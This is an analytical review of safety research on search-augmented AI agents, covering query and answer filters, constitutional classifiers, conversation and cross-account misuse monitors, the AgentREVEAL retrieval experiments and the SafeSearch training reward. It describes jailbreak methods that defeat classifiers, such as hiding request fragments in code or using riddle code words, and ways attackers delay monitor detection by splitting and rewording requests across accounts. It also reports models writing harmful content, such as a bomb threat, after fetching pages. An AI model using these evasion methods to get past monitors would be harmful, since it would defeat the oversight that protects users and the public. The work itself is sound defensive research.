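| A run with at least two alarms really is harmful | 21% | 4% |

When the filter's errors are correlated, leaks are rarer but much worse, because a run that gets past the filter once gets past it every time. False alarms likewise affect fewer people, but affect them repeatedly. The 4% figure for single alarms doesn't change, because the filter makes the same number of errors overall.

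The table also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the response to an alarm. If errors are independent, a harmful run almost never gets through five queries without setting off an alarm. Ending the run at the first alarm would therefore cut short nearly all harmful runs, though 10% of first queries would still reach the search engine. If errors are fully correlated, the same rule would miss one harmful run in ten completely.

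Real filters probably fall between these extremes, and real cascades may be shorter. In Yang and colleagues' human check, the Qwen agent averaged fewer than two queries per request. With two queries and independent errors, the chance that at least one query gets through is 19%.

### Constitutional classifiers

Yang and colleagues modelled their proposed retrieval-blocking classifier, which they did not test, on constitutional classifiers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed constitutional classifiers to stop jailbreaks and introduced them in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Developers write a set of rules, called a constitution, about which content is harmful, and use it to generate synthetic examples for training the classifiers. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer. The system refused 0.38% of production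 traffic and increased computation by 23%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past that version. An attacker can scatter pieces of a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. An attacker can also have the model answer in code words. In the paper's example, a riddle about "winter's breath" gets the model to describe how to make hydrochloric acid, and the answer looks innocent to a classifier that checks it without the riddle.

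The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing it. The team paid testers to break the systems. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

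This result is relevant to query filters because Zhan and colleagues' query judge is given a query without the request that led to it, much as the older output classifier processed an answer without its prompt. A query filter that was also given the request and the earlier queries would be closer to the exchange classifier. It might treat a search for a particular school's timetable differently after a question about fake bomb threats.

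The latest system also runs such checks with less computing. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. The computing overhead is 3.5% of the older design's. In a month-long trial on live traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

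The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the progress on refusals. A version of the older design rebuilt for comparison refused 0.073% of production traffic, and an intermediate version without the probe refused only 0.036%. The final version's main advantage over the intermediate one is that it needs less compute. It also had a lower rate of vulnerabilities, but one discovery is too few to show a difference.

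None of these tests involved search queries. The eight target questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the testers tried to get detailed answers from a model. Few ordinary users ask about such weapons, which helps keep the flag rate low. Yang and colleagues' requests also cover cybercrime, social engineering and fake news. A search filter with that range would have to judge many more ordinary queries, and the 0.05% figure is a poor guide to how often the filter would be wrong.

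### Monitors that read the whole sequence

A filter that reads one query at a time can't detect harm that arises only when the queries are combined. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for agents, each split by a program into an average of six steps. The split is meant to ensure that no single step contains both the capability and the specific details that make the task harmful. To check that the steps looked harmless, the researchers gave each one to three safety classifiers without the original task or the neighbouring steps.

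A monitor that reads the whole sequence should do better. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations in which a user gives an agent a task in pieces. The harmful tasks had a median of seven pieces. A monitor scored messages from 1 to 10 for suspicion, and in the main test this monitor was Google's open model Gemma 4. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

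Under this limit, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations, while one that read everything so far caught 95.6%. But the second monitor often flagged conversations too early. Pramod and colleagues also counted how often the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. This happened in only 16.6% of cases with the whole-conversation monitor, compared with 33.4% with the single-message monitor. Many of the whole-conversation monitor's early flags came at the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step.

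Performance improved when the monitor read the whole conversation but scored only the agent's latest action. It still caught 94.3% of the harmful conversations, and its first flag was well timed in 43.3%. It also scored 0.985 at telling runs hijacked by prompt injection from safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the monitor that judged the conversation's content scored 0.52. A search query is one of the agent's actions, so these results favour judging each query in the context of what came before it.

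Early alarms on real attacks matter because similar alarms also occur in conversations where the agent does nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations but had the agent refuse at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, the action-scoring monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. Yang and colleagues' agents often refused and then ran a harmless search on the same subject, and a monitor like this could well flag them too.

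The 10% limit is generous. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1% of the whole-conversation monitor's flags would be correct. Gemma also wrote the agents' side of every conversation and simulated the tools. The tasks were not specifically about search. The improvement from reading more context is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates may not hold for search agents.

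#### Attacks spread across accounts

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can still miss an attack spread across several. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built an attack in which one model divides a hacking task among agents in separate accounts and describes each part as routine engineering. An ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks split within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

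One defence gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one attack. Most requests never reach this step, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the pooled monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the pooled monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 75%. These gains are useful, but real traffic would probably contain a far smaller share of attacks than either test.

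Six testers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could place parts of the same attack in different groups and delay detection. The team then changed the monitor to compare each request with several related groups. Someone who spread a harmful search over many accounts could similarly delay detection by rewording the queries.

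Disguising a task can also worsen the answers an attacker gets, though not always. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that break up a request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. In Brown and colleagues' attack, the weaker model solved none of the hacking tasks alone, but solved between 36.7% and 40% by handing out pieces to a stronger model. Search queries are probably easier to split than science questions or hacking tasks, since a person can look up three facts separately without losing anything.

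Most search agents don't need a monitor this elaborate for a single request, because the agent writes all its queries within one run. A monitor can read the request, the reasoning and the queries together without looking at other accounts. Pooling searches across accounts would catch more determined users, but it means comparing many people's searches. Pramod and colleagues describe even a monitor of single conversations as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions".

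### The cost to legitimate researchers

Toxicologists, fraud investigators and journalists who cover extremism write some of the harmless queries that most resemble harmful ones. None of these studies measures how often a filter would block such queries. The closest evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who say their linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests at a higher rate but give no figure. Their production system can correct some of these errors because a larger classifier also contributes to the decision before the system refuses.

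The other experiments measured false-alarm rates on people whose legitimate requests look less like harmful ones. Brown and colleagues drew their harmless conversations from coding and web-browsing tasks. Their policy also treats security competition exercises as harmful, although students and professionals use them for practice. The team did this to have realistic attacks to detect, and says it isn't recommending that models refuse these exercises. In this test, though, blocking a security trainee would count as successfully stopping an attacker.

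A better test would run a filter on real queries from people in these professions and report the share blocked for each person. An average over all users would hide the problem, because a filter that misjudges one toxicology query will probably misjudge the next. An average false-alarm rate of 2% could mean that every user occasionally has a search blocked, or that one user in fifty can't use the agent for their work.

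## Experiments on when retrieval runs and how its results reach the model

A retrieval gate can control whether the agent searches, whether pages arrive before or after the model reads the request, and what form their text takes in the context. Developers have built many gates to control whether an agent searches, mostly to save time and money. Most of the safety evidence on timing and form comes from one experiment, AgentREVEAL.

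### Gates that decide whether to search

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide when to search. Before each sentence of its answer, the model writes a marker meaning yes, no or continue, and a yes starts a search. The operator can make searches rarer by raising the probability required for a yes. To create the training examples, the team asked GPT-4 whether outside documents would improve the response.

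None of the six tasks in the team's tests involved harmful requests, and the gate's training suggests that it would do little to stop them. Outside documents would help a model explain more fully how to build a weapon, so a gate trained on GPT-4's judgements of whether such documents help would tend to allow retrieval.

Newer methods use reinforcement learning. OTC-PO, as the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes it, penalises tool use so that the model drops redundant calls but still answers correctly. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), the penalty is measured against the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout from the same group. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports 18% to 25% fewer tool calls than ordinary GRPO training across nine maths and knowledge benchmarks, with better scores. In a comparison in *AdaTIR* (2026), OTC reduced the number of calls, but accuracy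 also fell, by 14.2% in one case.

All of these results concern accuracy and efficiency, not safety. OTC-PO's measure depends on which rollouts were correct, and correctness has no clear meaning for a harmful request until a developer defines it. If an immediate refusal counted as correct, the penalty would favour refusing without searching, which might be useful. Otherwise, training on maths and trivia teaches the model only to skip searches for things it already knows.

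The experiment closest to measuring safety tested whether models decline questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. With search, the models answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but eight of the nine declined fewer of the unanswerable ones. The share of unanswerable questions they declined fell by less than six percentage points in seven of those models, and from 60.8% to 27.5% in the eighth, a small model called Hermes3-3B.

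When the team's prompts included examples of declining to answer, six models declined an average of 63.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 50.2%, while their accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about two points. This doesn't show whether such prompts would also make models decline more harmful requests, because models decline unanswerable questions for lack of information, and the information sought in a harmful request usually exists.

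### How AgentREVEAL works

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) designed AgentREVEAL to separate causes that earlier tests had mixed together. When an agent searches freely, its queries, the pages it finds and when it fetches them all vary at once. The researchers chose the page in advance and used the same saved copy throughout, so they could vary only how it reached the model.

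The researchers took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, which covers subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and copyright. For each request they gathered up to five real web pages, 1,405 in all. One language model wrote the search queries, and GPT-4 rated each page from 1 to 5 for relevance and for stance. A stance of 1 means the page opposes the behaviour, and a 5 means it provides exactly what the request asks for. The researchers kept only pages rated at least 3 for relevance.

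Eight open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters then answered the requests in four set-ups:

- **No page.** The model receives only the harmful request.
- **Pasted page.** The user's message contains the text of the page, followed by the request.
- **Fetch for the request.** A single message tells the model to open the page and carry out the harmful request based on its content. The model calls a fetching tool and then answers.
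- **DEFER** (Decoupled Execution of Fetching and Explicit Request). A first message asks the model only to fetch the page. A second message then makes the harmful request.

GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Its scores matched human ratings fairly well (weighted kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows the mean harm scores.

| Model | No page | Pasted page | Fetch for the request | DEFER |
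|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.83 | 3.22 | 2.81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.97 | 3.03 | 3.45 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.59 | 3.07 | 2.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.70 | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.46 | 2.17 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.78 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.44 |

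Fetching a page for the harmful request raised average harm by 0.86 points. Pasting in the same text raised it by 0.67, so the text accounted for most of the increase and fetching it added a smaller amount. The share of answers rated harmful (a score of 3 or more) rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% with a fetched one.

The average gap between fetching and pasting also does not hold for every model. It was statistically reliable in five of the eight, and in the other three the pasted page scored slightly higher. Llama's figure for fetching is hard to interpret because 47% of its answers in this set-up were further tool calls instead of prose.

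The gap may arise because models treat text differently when it looks like the output of a tool. To test this, the team put the pasted text between the same tags that surround fetched text. Real fetching still scored higher in eight of nine models, by an average of 0.17 points.

### Why fetching earlier lowers harm

DEFER lowered average harm from 2.66 to 2.44, and the fall was reliable in seven of the eight models. It brought harm back to about the level with no page in Gemma and Llama, but harm stayed roughly 0.9 to 1.2 points above that level in the three smaller Qwen models.

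Nawal and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call commitment bias. They argue that a model is less likely to refuse once it has fetched a page to carry out a harmful request. They tested two other explanations on six of the models, using only the pages that directly provided what the request asked for. DEFER lowered harm by 0.29 points on those pages.

DEFER adds a turn to the conversation, which might give the model another chance to refuse. To test this, the team placed a harmless greeting before the ordinary message that asks for the fetch and the answer together. The greeting lowered harm by 0.10 points, and the change was reliable in only two models. The extra turn therefore explains at most about a third of DEFER's average improvement. In Granite, however, the greeting alone lowered harm more than DEFER did.

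The page might also lose influence as the conversation moves on. Inserting an unrelated trivia question between the fetch and the harmful request lowered harm by a further 0.11 points, and a second question lowered it by only 0.02 more.

These controls don't rule out a simpler explanation, the order of the text. When the agent fetches for the harmful request, a long page separates the request from the answer. With DEFER, the request comes after the page, directly before the answer. The pasted-page set-up has the same order as DEFER and almost the same average harm, 2.47 compared with 2.44. Models may refuse more readily when the harmful request is the most recent text in the context, whether or not they fetched anything for it. Pasting the page after the request would help to separate the two explanations, but none of the set-ups does this.

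DEFER raised average accuracy in the team's only test of usefulness. Seven models answered 94 trivia questions each, and every question came with a link to the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Average accuracy was 68.5% when the model fetched the page and answered in one turn, and 85.0% with DEFER. Because the models always had the right page, the test measures how well they read a page, not how well they search.

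### Smaller effects on commercial models

The team also ran DEFER on six commercial models, using only pages that oppose the behaviour. The first two numeric columns show harmful rates. In the last column, a positive number means DEFER lowered the mean harm score.

| Model | Fetch for the request | DEFER | Reduction in mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.1% | 8.5% | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0.26 |
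| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.0% | 9.6% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 11.6% | 10.4% | 0.07 |
| o4-mini | 2.9% | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.1% | 32.7% | −0.37 |

Nawal and colleagues count this as support in five of six models, but three of the five improvements are tiny. The difference is about three harmful answers out of 274 for o4-mini and about two out of 173 for GPT-4. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude improved clearly, with harmful rates falling by half or more.

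DeepSeek-V3 moved in the opposite direction, and by more than any other model. It gave about 27 more harmful answers over 281 requests with DEFER than without it. The paper does not explain why. Because DEFER could make a product less safe, a developer would need to test it on each model before using it. All six models are also well behind current ones, which may respond differently.

### Whether DEFER could work when the agent chooses its pages

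DEFER suits products where the page is known in advance, such as an assistant that reads a link from the user or answers questions about an open document. The software could fetch the page first and then give the model the user's request. It would have to separate the link from the rest of the message. Because it would fetch the page before the model had assessed the request, a developer might want a classifier to check the whole message first.

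An agent that chooses its own pages can't work this way, because it needs the request to write a query. By the time a page arrives, the agent has already searched for material on the harmful request, which is the situation DEFER is meant to prevent. The problem grows when the agent searches several times, because it must read each page with the request in mind to decide what to search for next.

A developer could use two copies of the model, one to read the request and do the searching, and another to receive all the retrieved pages followed by the request. If the benefit comes from the order of the text, a single agent might get it from software that repeats the user's request after each retrieved page. Nawal and colleagues did not test either arrangement, and the harmful queries would still be sent under both.

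One test measured how often models start fetching when no message names a page. Each of 11 models received 296 of the harmful requests, an instruction to consult the web and an optional fetching tool. Qwen-2.5-3B called the tool for 85.1% of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B for 54.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%. A model that refuses before it fetches doesn't need DEFER, and these results suggest that some models do so far more often than others. The test recorded only the decision to fetch, so it doesn't show how harmful the answers would have been.

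### Why pages that warn against the behaviour still raise harm

In AgentREVEAL, the models gave more harmful answers after fetching a page full of warnings than with no page. The researchers call this the Safe Source Paradox. The next table shows mean harm when the model fetched a page for the request. The off-topic pages are explained below.

| Model | No page | Off-topic page | Page opposing the behaviour | Page providing what was asked |
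|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.94 | 1.84 | 2.64 | 3.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.19 | 2.90 | 3.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.68 | 1.97 | 2.65 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 1.92 | 1.68 | 2.10 | 2.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.36 | 1.97 | 2.81 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 1.70 | 2.32 | 3.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 2.14 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.86 |
| Average | 1.80 | 1.72 | 2.25 | 2.91 |

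In one test, the prompt was a request for a convincing bomb threat. Qwen-2.5-14B refused when it had no retrieved page. The team then had it fetch an emergency plan for fire wardens, which covers evacuation and how to record a threat. This time the model wrote a complete threat in the first person and added a note that such threats are illegal.

The effect of a warning page varies widely between models. The three smaller Qwen models account for nearly three quarters of the total effect. Without them, the average increase is 0.20 points instead of 0.45. Gemma's score fell slightly. Much of the other research on search agents also relies on Qwen-2.5 models, so its results may overstate the danger for other model families.

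#### Evidence that the harm comes from the model's own knowledge

Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page about a harmful subject brings out related knowledge the model already has, whatever the page's attitude to the subject. They examined 100 requests for each of two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. Warning pages raised harm on 26 requests for one model and 28 for the other. In those cases, the answers scored above 4 on average, while the pages scored about 2 when rated on the same scale as if they were answers. Around 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear in the page, so the models were not simply copying.

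The team then had GPT-4o rewrite the warning pages to remove words specific to the harmful subject while keeping the disapproving tone. They measured the probability that an answer would open with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry". For the 7B model, it was 0.83 with no page, 0.18 with the warning page and 0.65 with the rewritten page. The 14B model showed the same pattern. The paper says these figures cover 50 requests per model, drawn from the same 100, on which warning pages had raised harm. However, it counts only 26 and 28 such requests for the two models elsewhere. The pattern is still strong, but it is unclear which requests were tested.

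The off-topic test supports the same conclusion. The team replaced each relevant page with one about cash-machine malware, the drug MDMA or the Linux security flaw Dirty COW, and checked that the new page was unrelated to the request. Average harm was 1.72, about the same as with no page. Some of these pages give detailed instructions for other crimes, so a dangerous page raises harm only if it concerns the same subject as the request.

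This result is evidence against Yu and colleagues' argument that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe. The prompt's wording does not explain the result either, since the instruction to answer "based on the content" was the same for relevant and off-topic pages.

However, that instruction may have lowered the off-topic scores. A model told to rely on a page about cash machines can decline to write a bomb threat because the page contains nothing useful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found many refusals of this kind. With no documents, one model refused a harmful question because it was harmful, but with random documents it apologised that they covered only gardening and plant management. The AgentREVEAL measurement would also count an apology for missing information as a refusal. Off-topic pages may therefore leave a model without material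 instead of making it more careful.

#### An independent test of relevance

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also checked the main claim by asking five open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear somewhere on Wikipedia. They gave the models no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, or random documents. They counted an answer as unsafe when at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

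Documents that contained the answer raised the rate of unsafe answers in all five models. Documents on the same subject without the answer clearly raised the rate only in Qwen-2.5-7B. The rate was slightly higher in Phi-4, and in Gemma, Llama and Ministral it stayed near the level with no documents or fell below it. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, the Qwen model wrote that the documents didn't contain the information, then listed steps anyway.

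This supports the idea that a relevant page can elicit information a model learned in training, but mainly for Qwen. Unlike AgentREVEAL, the experiment used only Wikipedia and gave the models the documents directly, without a tool call. Both tests still found strong effects in Qwen-2.5-7B and weak or no effects in Gemma and Llama. Relevance probably matters for every model when the page contains the harmful answer, while pages that only discuss the subject are dangerous for just some models.

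Results on commercial models fit this reading. In AgentREVEAL, warning pages raised mean harm by less than 0.1 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 in DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 in the two Gemini models. These averages exclude requests for copyrighted text, because the warning pages for those discuss enforcement rather than the work itself. On those requests, the warning pages lowered harm by at least 1.75 points in four of the six models, and including them would turn the average increase into a decrease for some of the four.

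#### What this means for filters that pass "safe" sources

A document filter might keep pages that condemn a harmful activity and remove those that assist it. If the agents had fetched only pages that condemn the activity, average harm in AgentREVEAL would have been 2.25 instead of 2.66. That would be a worthwhile gain, but slightly less than half of the reduction needed to return to 1.80. The estimate is rough because pages with different stances also differ in length, source and detail.

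A list of trusted websites would probably be a weaker defence, because even the most trusted source on it can contain the answer to a harmful question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser drew all their documents from Wikipedia. With the relevant article in the context, the five models answered between 41% and 91% of the harmful questions correctly, compared with between 6% and 26% without documents.

Filtering by relevance has a different problem. The purpose of a search is to find relevant pages, so a filter can't remove them for everyone. It could remove them only when the request is harmful, but a system that recognises a harmful request could refuse it instead.

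Retrieved pages can make models more cautious in other circumstances, such as when a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues found that models declined to answer such questions between 89% and 99% of the time when all the relevant evidence they retrieved indicated that there was no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all of it pointed to a false answer. A page explaining that nobody knows the answer removes the basis for giving one, whereas a model that reads why bomb threats are wrong is still just as able to write one. The figures also depend on what the models happened to retrieve. When the team added ten cautionary documents per question to the collection, the share of questions the models declined rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%.

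### Tests of filters and of other ways to present a page

Nawal and colleagues also tested several protections that a developer might add around the model. Each of their filters used Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, as its classifier.

The page filter gave the classifier the text of each page without the request. It flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly provided the requested material and 18.8% of those that opposed the behaviour. Three quarters of all the pages passed. The filter would therefore have left most of the harmful material in place. The team didn't rerun the agents with it, so its effect on their answers is unknown.

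#### Summaries and extracts

Developers often shorten pages before giving them to a model, which also controls how results enter the context. The team replaced each page with a 400-word factual summary. Average harm across six models was 0.92 points higher with a fetched page than with no page, but only 0.58 points higher with a summary. With summaries, Llama's harmful rate fell slightly below its level with no page, while the other five models' rates stayed above theirs.

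Extracts worked less well. The software split each page into pieces and gave the model the five that best matched the harmful request. The difference fell only from 0.92 to 0.88, and the harmful rate rose in Granite and Phi. Ranking by similarity selects the most relevant text, which is right for a useful search system but the worst choice for safety when the request is harmful.

#### A joint check of the request and the page

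A joint check gives the classifier the request and the page together. It intercepted 86.1% of 577 harmful pairs and none of 488 pairs made from trivia questions and their pages. Replacing the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page lowered the interception rate to 35.0%.

The researchers conclude that the check depends mostly on the request and would let risky pages through when the request looks innocent. Their figures strongly support the first claim. Llama Guard flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests when it had only the request, and adding the page lowered that rate by 11 points.

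The fall to 35.0% is less clearly a failure, because someone who asks for a summary of an evacuation plan should get it. The check still blocked 27.4% of the warning pages under the neutral instruction. Pages with direct instructions are more serious, and it blocked 42.2% of those. The team didn't measure what the agents would have written for the neutral request, so we don't know how much harm the missed cases would have caused.

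The result for the request alone may be the most practical, because a simple classifier could stop nearly all of these harmful requests before any retrieval, with very little computation. But the HarmBench requests state their harmful aims openly, and trivia questions are easy to recognise as harmless. A disguised request, or a legitimate one from a toxicologist, would be much harder to classify.

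#### A filter on the answer

The last filter checked each finished answer together with the harmful request and replaced flagged answers with a refusal. The table shows harmful rates before and after, averaged over the eight models. The starting rates differ slightly from those in the paper's main results.

| Set-up | No filter | With filter | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
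| Pasted page | 37.9% | 5.0% | 14–18% |
| Fetch for the request | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |
| DEFER | 38.1% | 4.3% | 15–19% |

Nawal and colleagues emphasise that, even with the filter, the harmful rate was higher with retrieval than without it, at 5.1% compared with 3.6%, a relative difference of 42%. But the filter reduced that gap from 21.8 percentage points to 1.5. It caught about 89% of the harmful answers that agents gave after fetching a page, and made those agents much safer than an unfiltered model with no page. No other protection in the study was nearly as effective. The filter was also far more effective than the query and document filters that Zhan and colleagues tested, though those tests used different agents, requests and judges.

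Up to a quarter of answers in the fetching set-up were false positives. The test contained only harmful requests, so these were answers to harmful requests that GPT-4o rated as acceptable but Llama Guard flagged. Many were probably partial refusals or general remarks on the subject, and the user would lose little if a plain refusal replaced them. The experiment doesn't measure how often the filter would block good answers to ordinary questions, which matters more to a developer.

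## Training experiments that add a safety term to the reward

A filter on answers has to run every time someone uses the agent, and it acts only after the agent has searched and written something harmful. Training can make the agent less likely to search for or write harmful material. In the main experiment of this kind on search agents, Zhan and colleagues tested SafeSearch, a training method that adds harmful requests to the training data and rewards the agent for handling them safely.

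### How the SafeSearch reward works

The agent trains on the 79,168 ordinary questions used in utility-only training, plus 12,204 harmful requests, which make up about 13% of the data. The harmful requests are jailbreak prompts from the training portion of WildTeaming.

For an ordinary question, the reward is still 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, with a deduction of 0.1 for bad format. A harmful request has no reference answer to match. Instead, the judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, labels the finished answer safe or unsafe and rates the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. It also labels each query safe or unsafe. The total reward for a harmful request x and a rollout y is:

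r_safety(x, y) = λs · Σᵢ [ r_final(x, y) · 1{i = L} + λq · r_query(i) ]

The sum runs over the rollout's tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes one at a time. The symbols have these meanings:

- **i** is a token's position in the rollout, and **L** is the position of the last token.
- **1{i = L}** is 1 at the last token and 0 everywhere else, so the final reward counts once.
- **r_final** is the helpfulness rating if the answer is safe, and −1.5 if it is unsafe.
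- **r_query(i)** is η^(t−1) · v(t) if token i is the last token of the agent's t-th query and t is no greater than K. Otherwise it is 0.
- **v(t)** is +1.0 if the t-th query is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe.
- **η** is a discount of 0.9, which makes later queries count for less.
- **K** is the largest number of queries that can affect the reward, set at 3.
- **λq** is the weight of the query-level reward, set at 0.01.
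- **λs** scales the whole safety reward against the reward for ordinary questions. With PPO it is 0.5.

Suppose a user asks how to track someone without their consent. The agent searches for ways to hide a tracker in a car, which the judge labels unsafe. It then searches for stalking laws, which is safe, and gives a safe answer with a helpfulness rating of 3.

The unsafe query contributes −3.5 and the safe one contributes 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. Their sum is −2.6, which the weight of 0.01 scales to −0.026. The total reward is 0.5 × (3 − 0.026) = 1.487. If both queries had been safe, they would have contributed 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the total would have been 0.5 × (3 + 0.019) = 1.5095.

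The next table compares these two rollouts with some others.

| Rollout on a harmful request | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two safe queries, safe answer rated 3 | 0.5 × (3 + 0.019) | 1.5095 |
| No search, safe answer rated 3 | 0.5 × 3 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe query, safe query, safe answer rated 3 | 0.5 × (3 − 0.026) | 1.487 |
| No search, flat refusal | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe query, flat refusal | 0.5 × (1 − 0.035) | 0.4825 |
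| Two safe queries, harmful answer | 0.5 × (−1.5 + 0.019) | −0.7405 |

### What this reward encourages

The query term has very little effect on the reward. In the worked example, making the first query safe raises the reward by 0.0225, while one more point of helpfulness would raise it by 0.5. Three safe queries add about 0.014 and three unsafe ones subtract about 0.047, so the queries can change the reward by at most about 0.06, roughly an eighth of the effect of one helpfulness point.

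The penalty for an unsafe query is 3.5 times the reward for a safe one. Under the safety term alone, a search raises the expected reward only if the judge is at least 78% likely to label the query safe. The agent can therefore raise its score on harmful requests by writing safer queries or by not searching.

Before scaling, the final reward gives 1 for a flat refusal, 4 for a full answer that stays within the safety rules, and −1.5 for an unsafe answer. An agent therefore earns more on average by attempting a full answer than by refusing, as long as the chance of an unsafe label is below about 55%. This helps explain the results when the team removed parts of the reward.

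#### Why the position of the query reward may matter

PPO credits each token by comparing the rewards that arrive at or after it with a prediction from PPO's second network. The penalty for an unsafe query arrives at that query's last token, so it lowers the credit of the query and the reasoning before it but does not affect the credit of later text. If the penalty arrived at the end of the rollout, an unsafe first query would also lower the credit of a safe second one.

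Many PPO set-ups also give less weight to rewards that arrive long after a token. The final reward then has less effect on the query's tokens, while the query's own penalty keeps nearly its full weight. Once the agent reliably gives safe answers to some kind of request, the second network can predict the final reward closely, so differences between queries make up more of the remaining training signal.

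These are reasons to expect an effect, but Zhan and colleagues did not measure it. They did not compare their reward with one that applies the same penalty at the end.

Standard GRPO gives each rollout a single score, so it ignores where in the rollout the penalty occurred. A tiny query term could still matter, because GRPO divides each rollout's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose all five rollouts in a group make one query and give a safe answer rated 3, but one of the queries is unsafe. With the λs of 0.1 that the team used for GRPO, four rollouts get a reward of 0.301 and the fifth gets 0.2965. After the division, the four score +0.5 and the fifth scores −2, however small the original difference was. If the group also contains harmful answers, the spread is far larger and the query term has almost no effect.

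### Results

The table shows harmful rates on the three sets of harmful requests and exact-match accuracy on ordinary questions, from the latest version of the paper.

| Agent | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% | 28.1% | 30.7% |
| 7B, utility-only, PPO | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% | 38.3% | 38.7% |
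| 7B, SafeSearch, PPO | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% | 39.8% | 40.8% |
| 7B, utility-only, GRPO | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% | 54.7% | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| 7B, SafeSearch, GRPO | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 53.7% | 40.1% | 42.1% |
| 3B, untrained | 39.8% | 52.7% | 87.5% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 19.5% |
| 3B, utility-only, PPO | 51.4% | 63.5% | 88.6% | 49.5% | 34.7% | 28.5% |
| 3B, SafeSearch, PPO | 14.3% | 15.0% | 48.9% | 49.0% | 33.4% | 29.9% |

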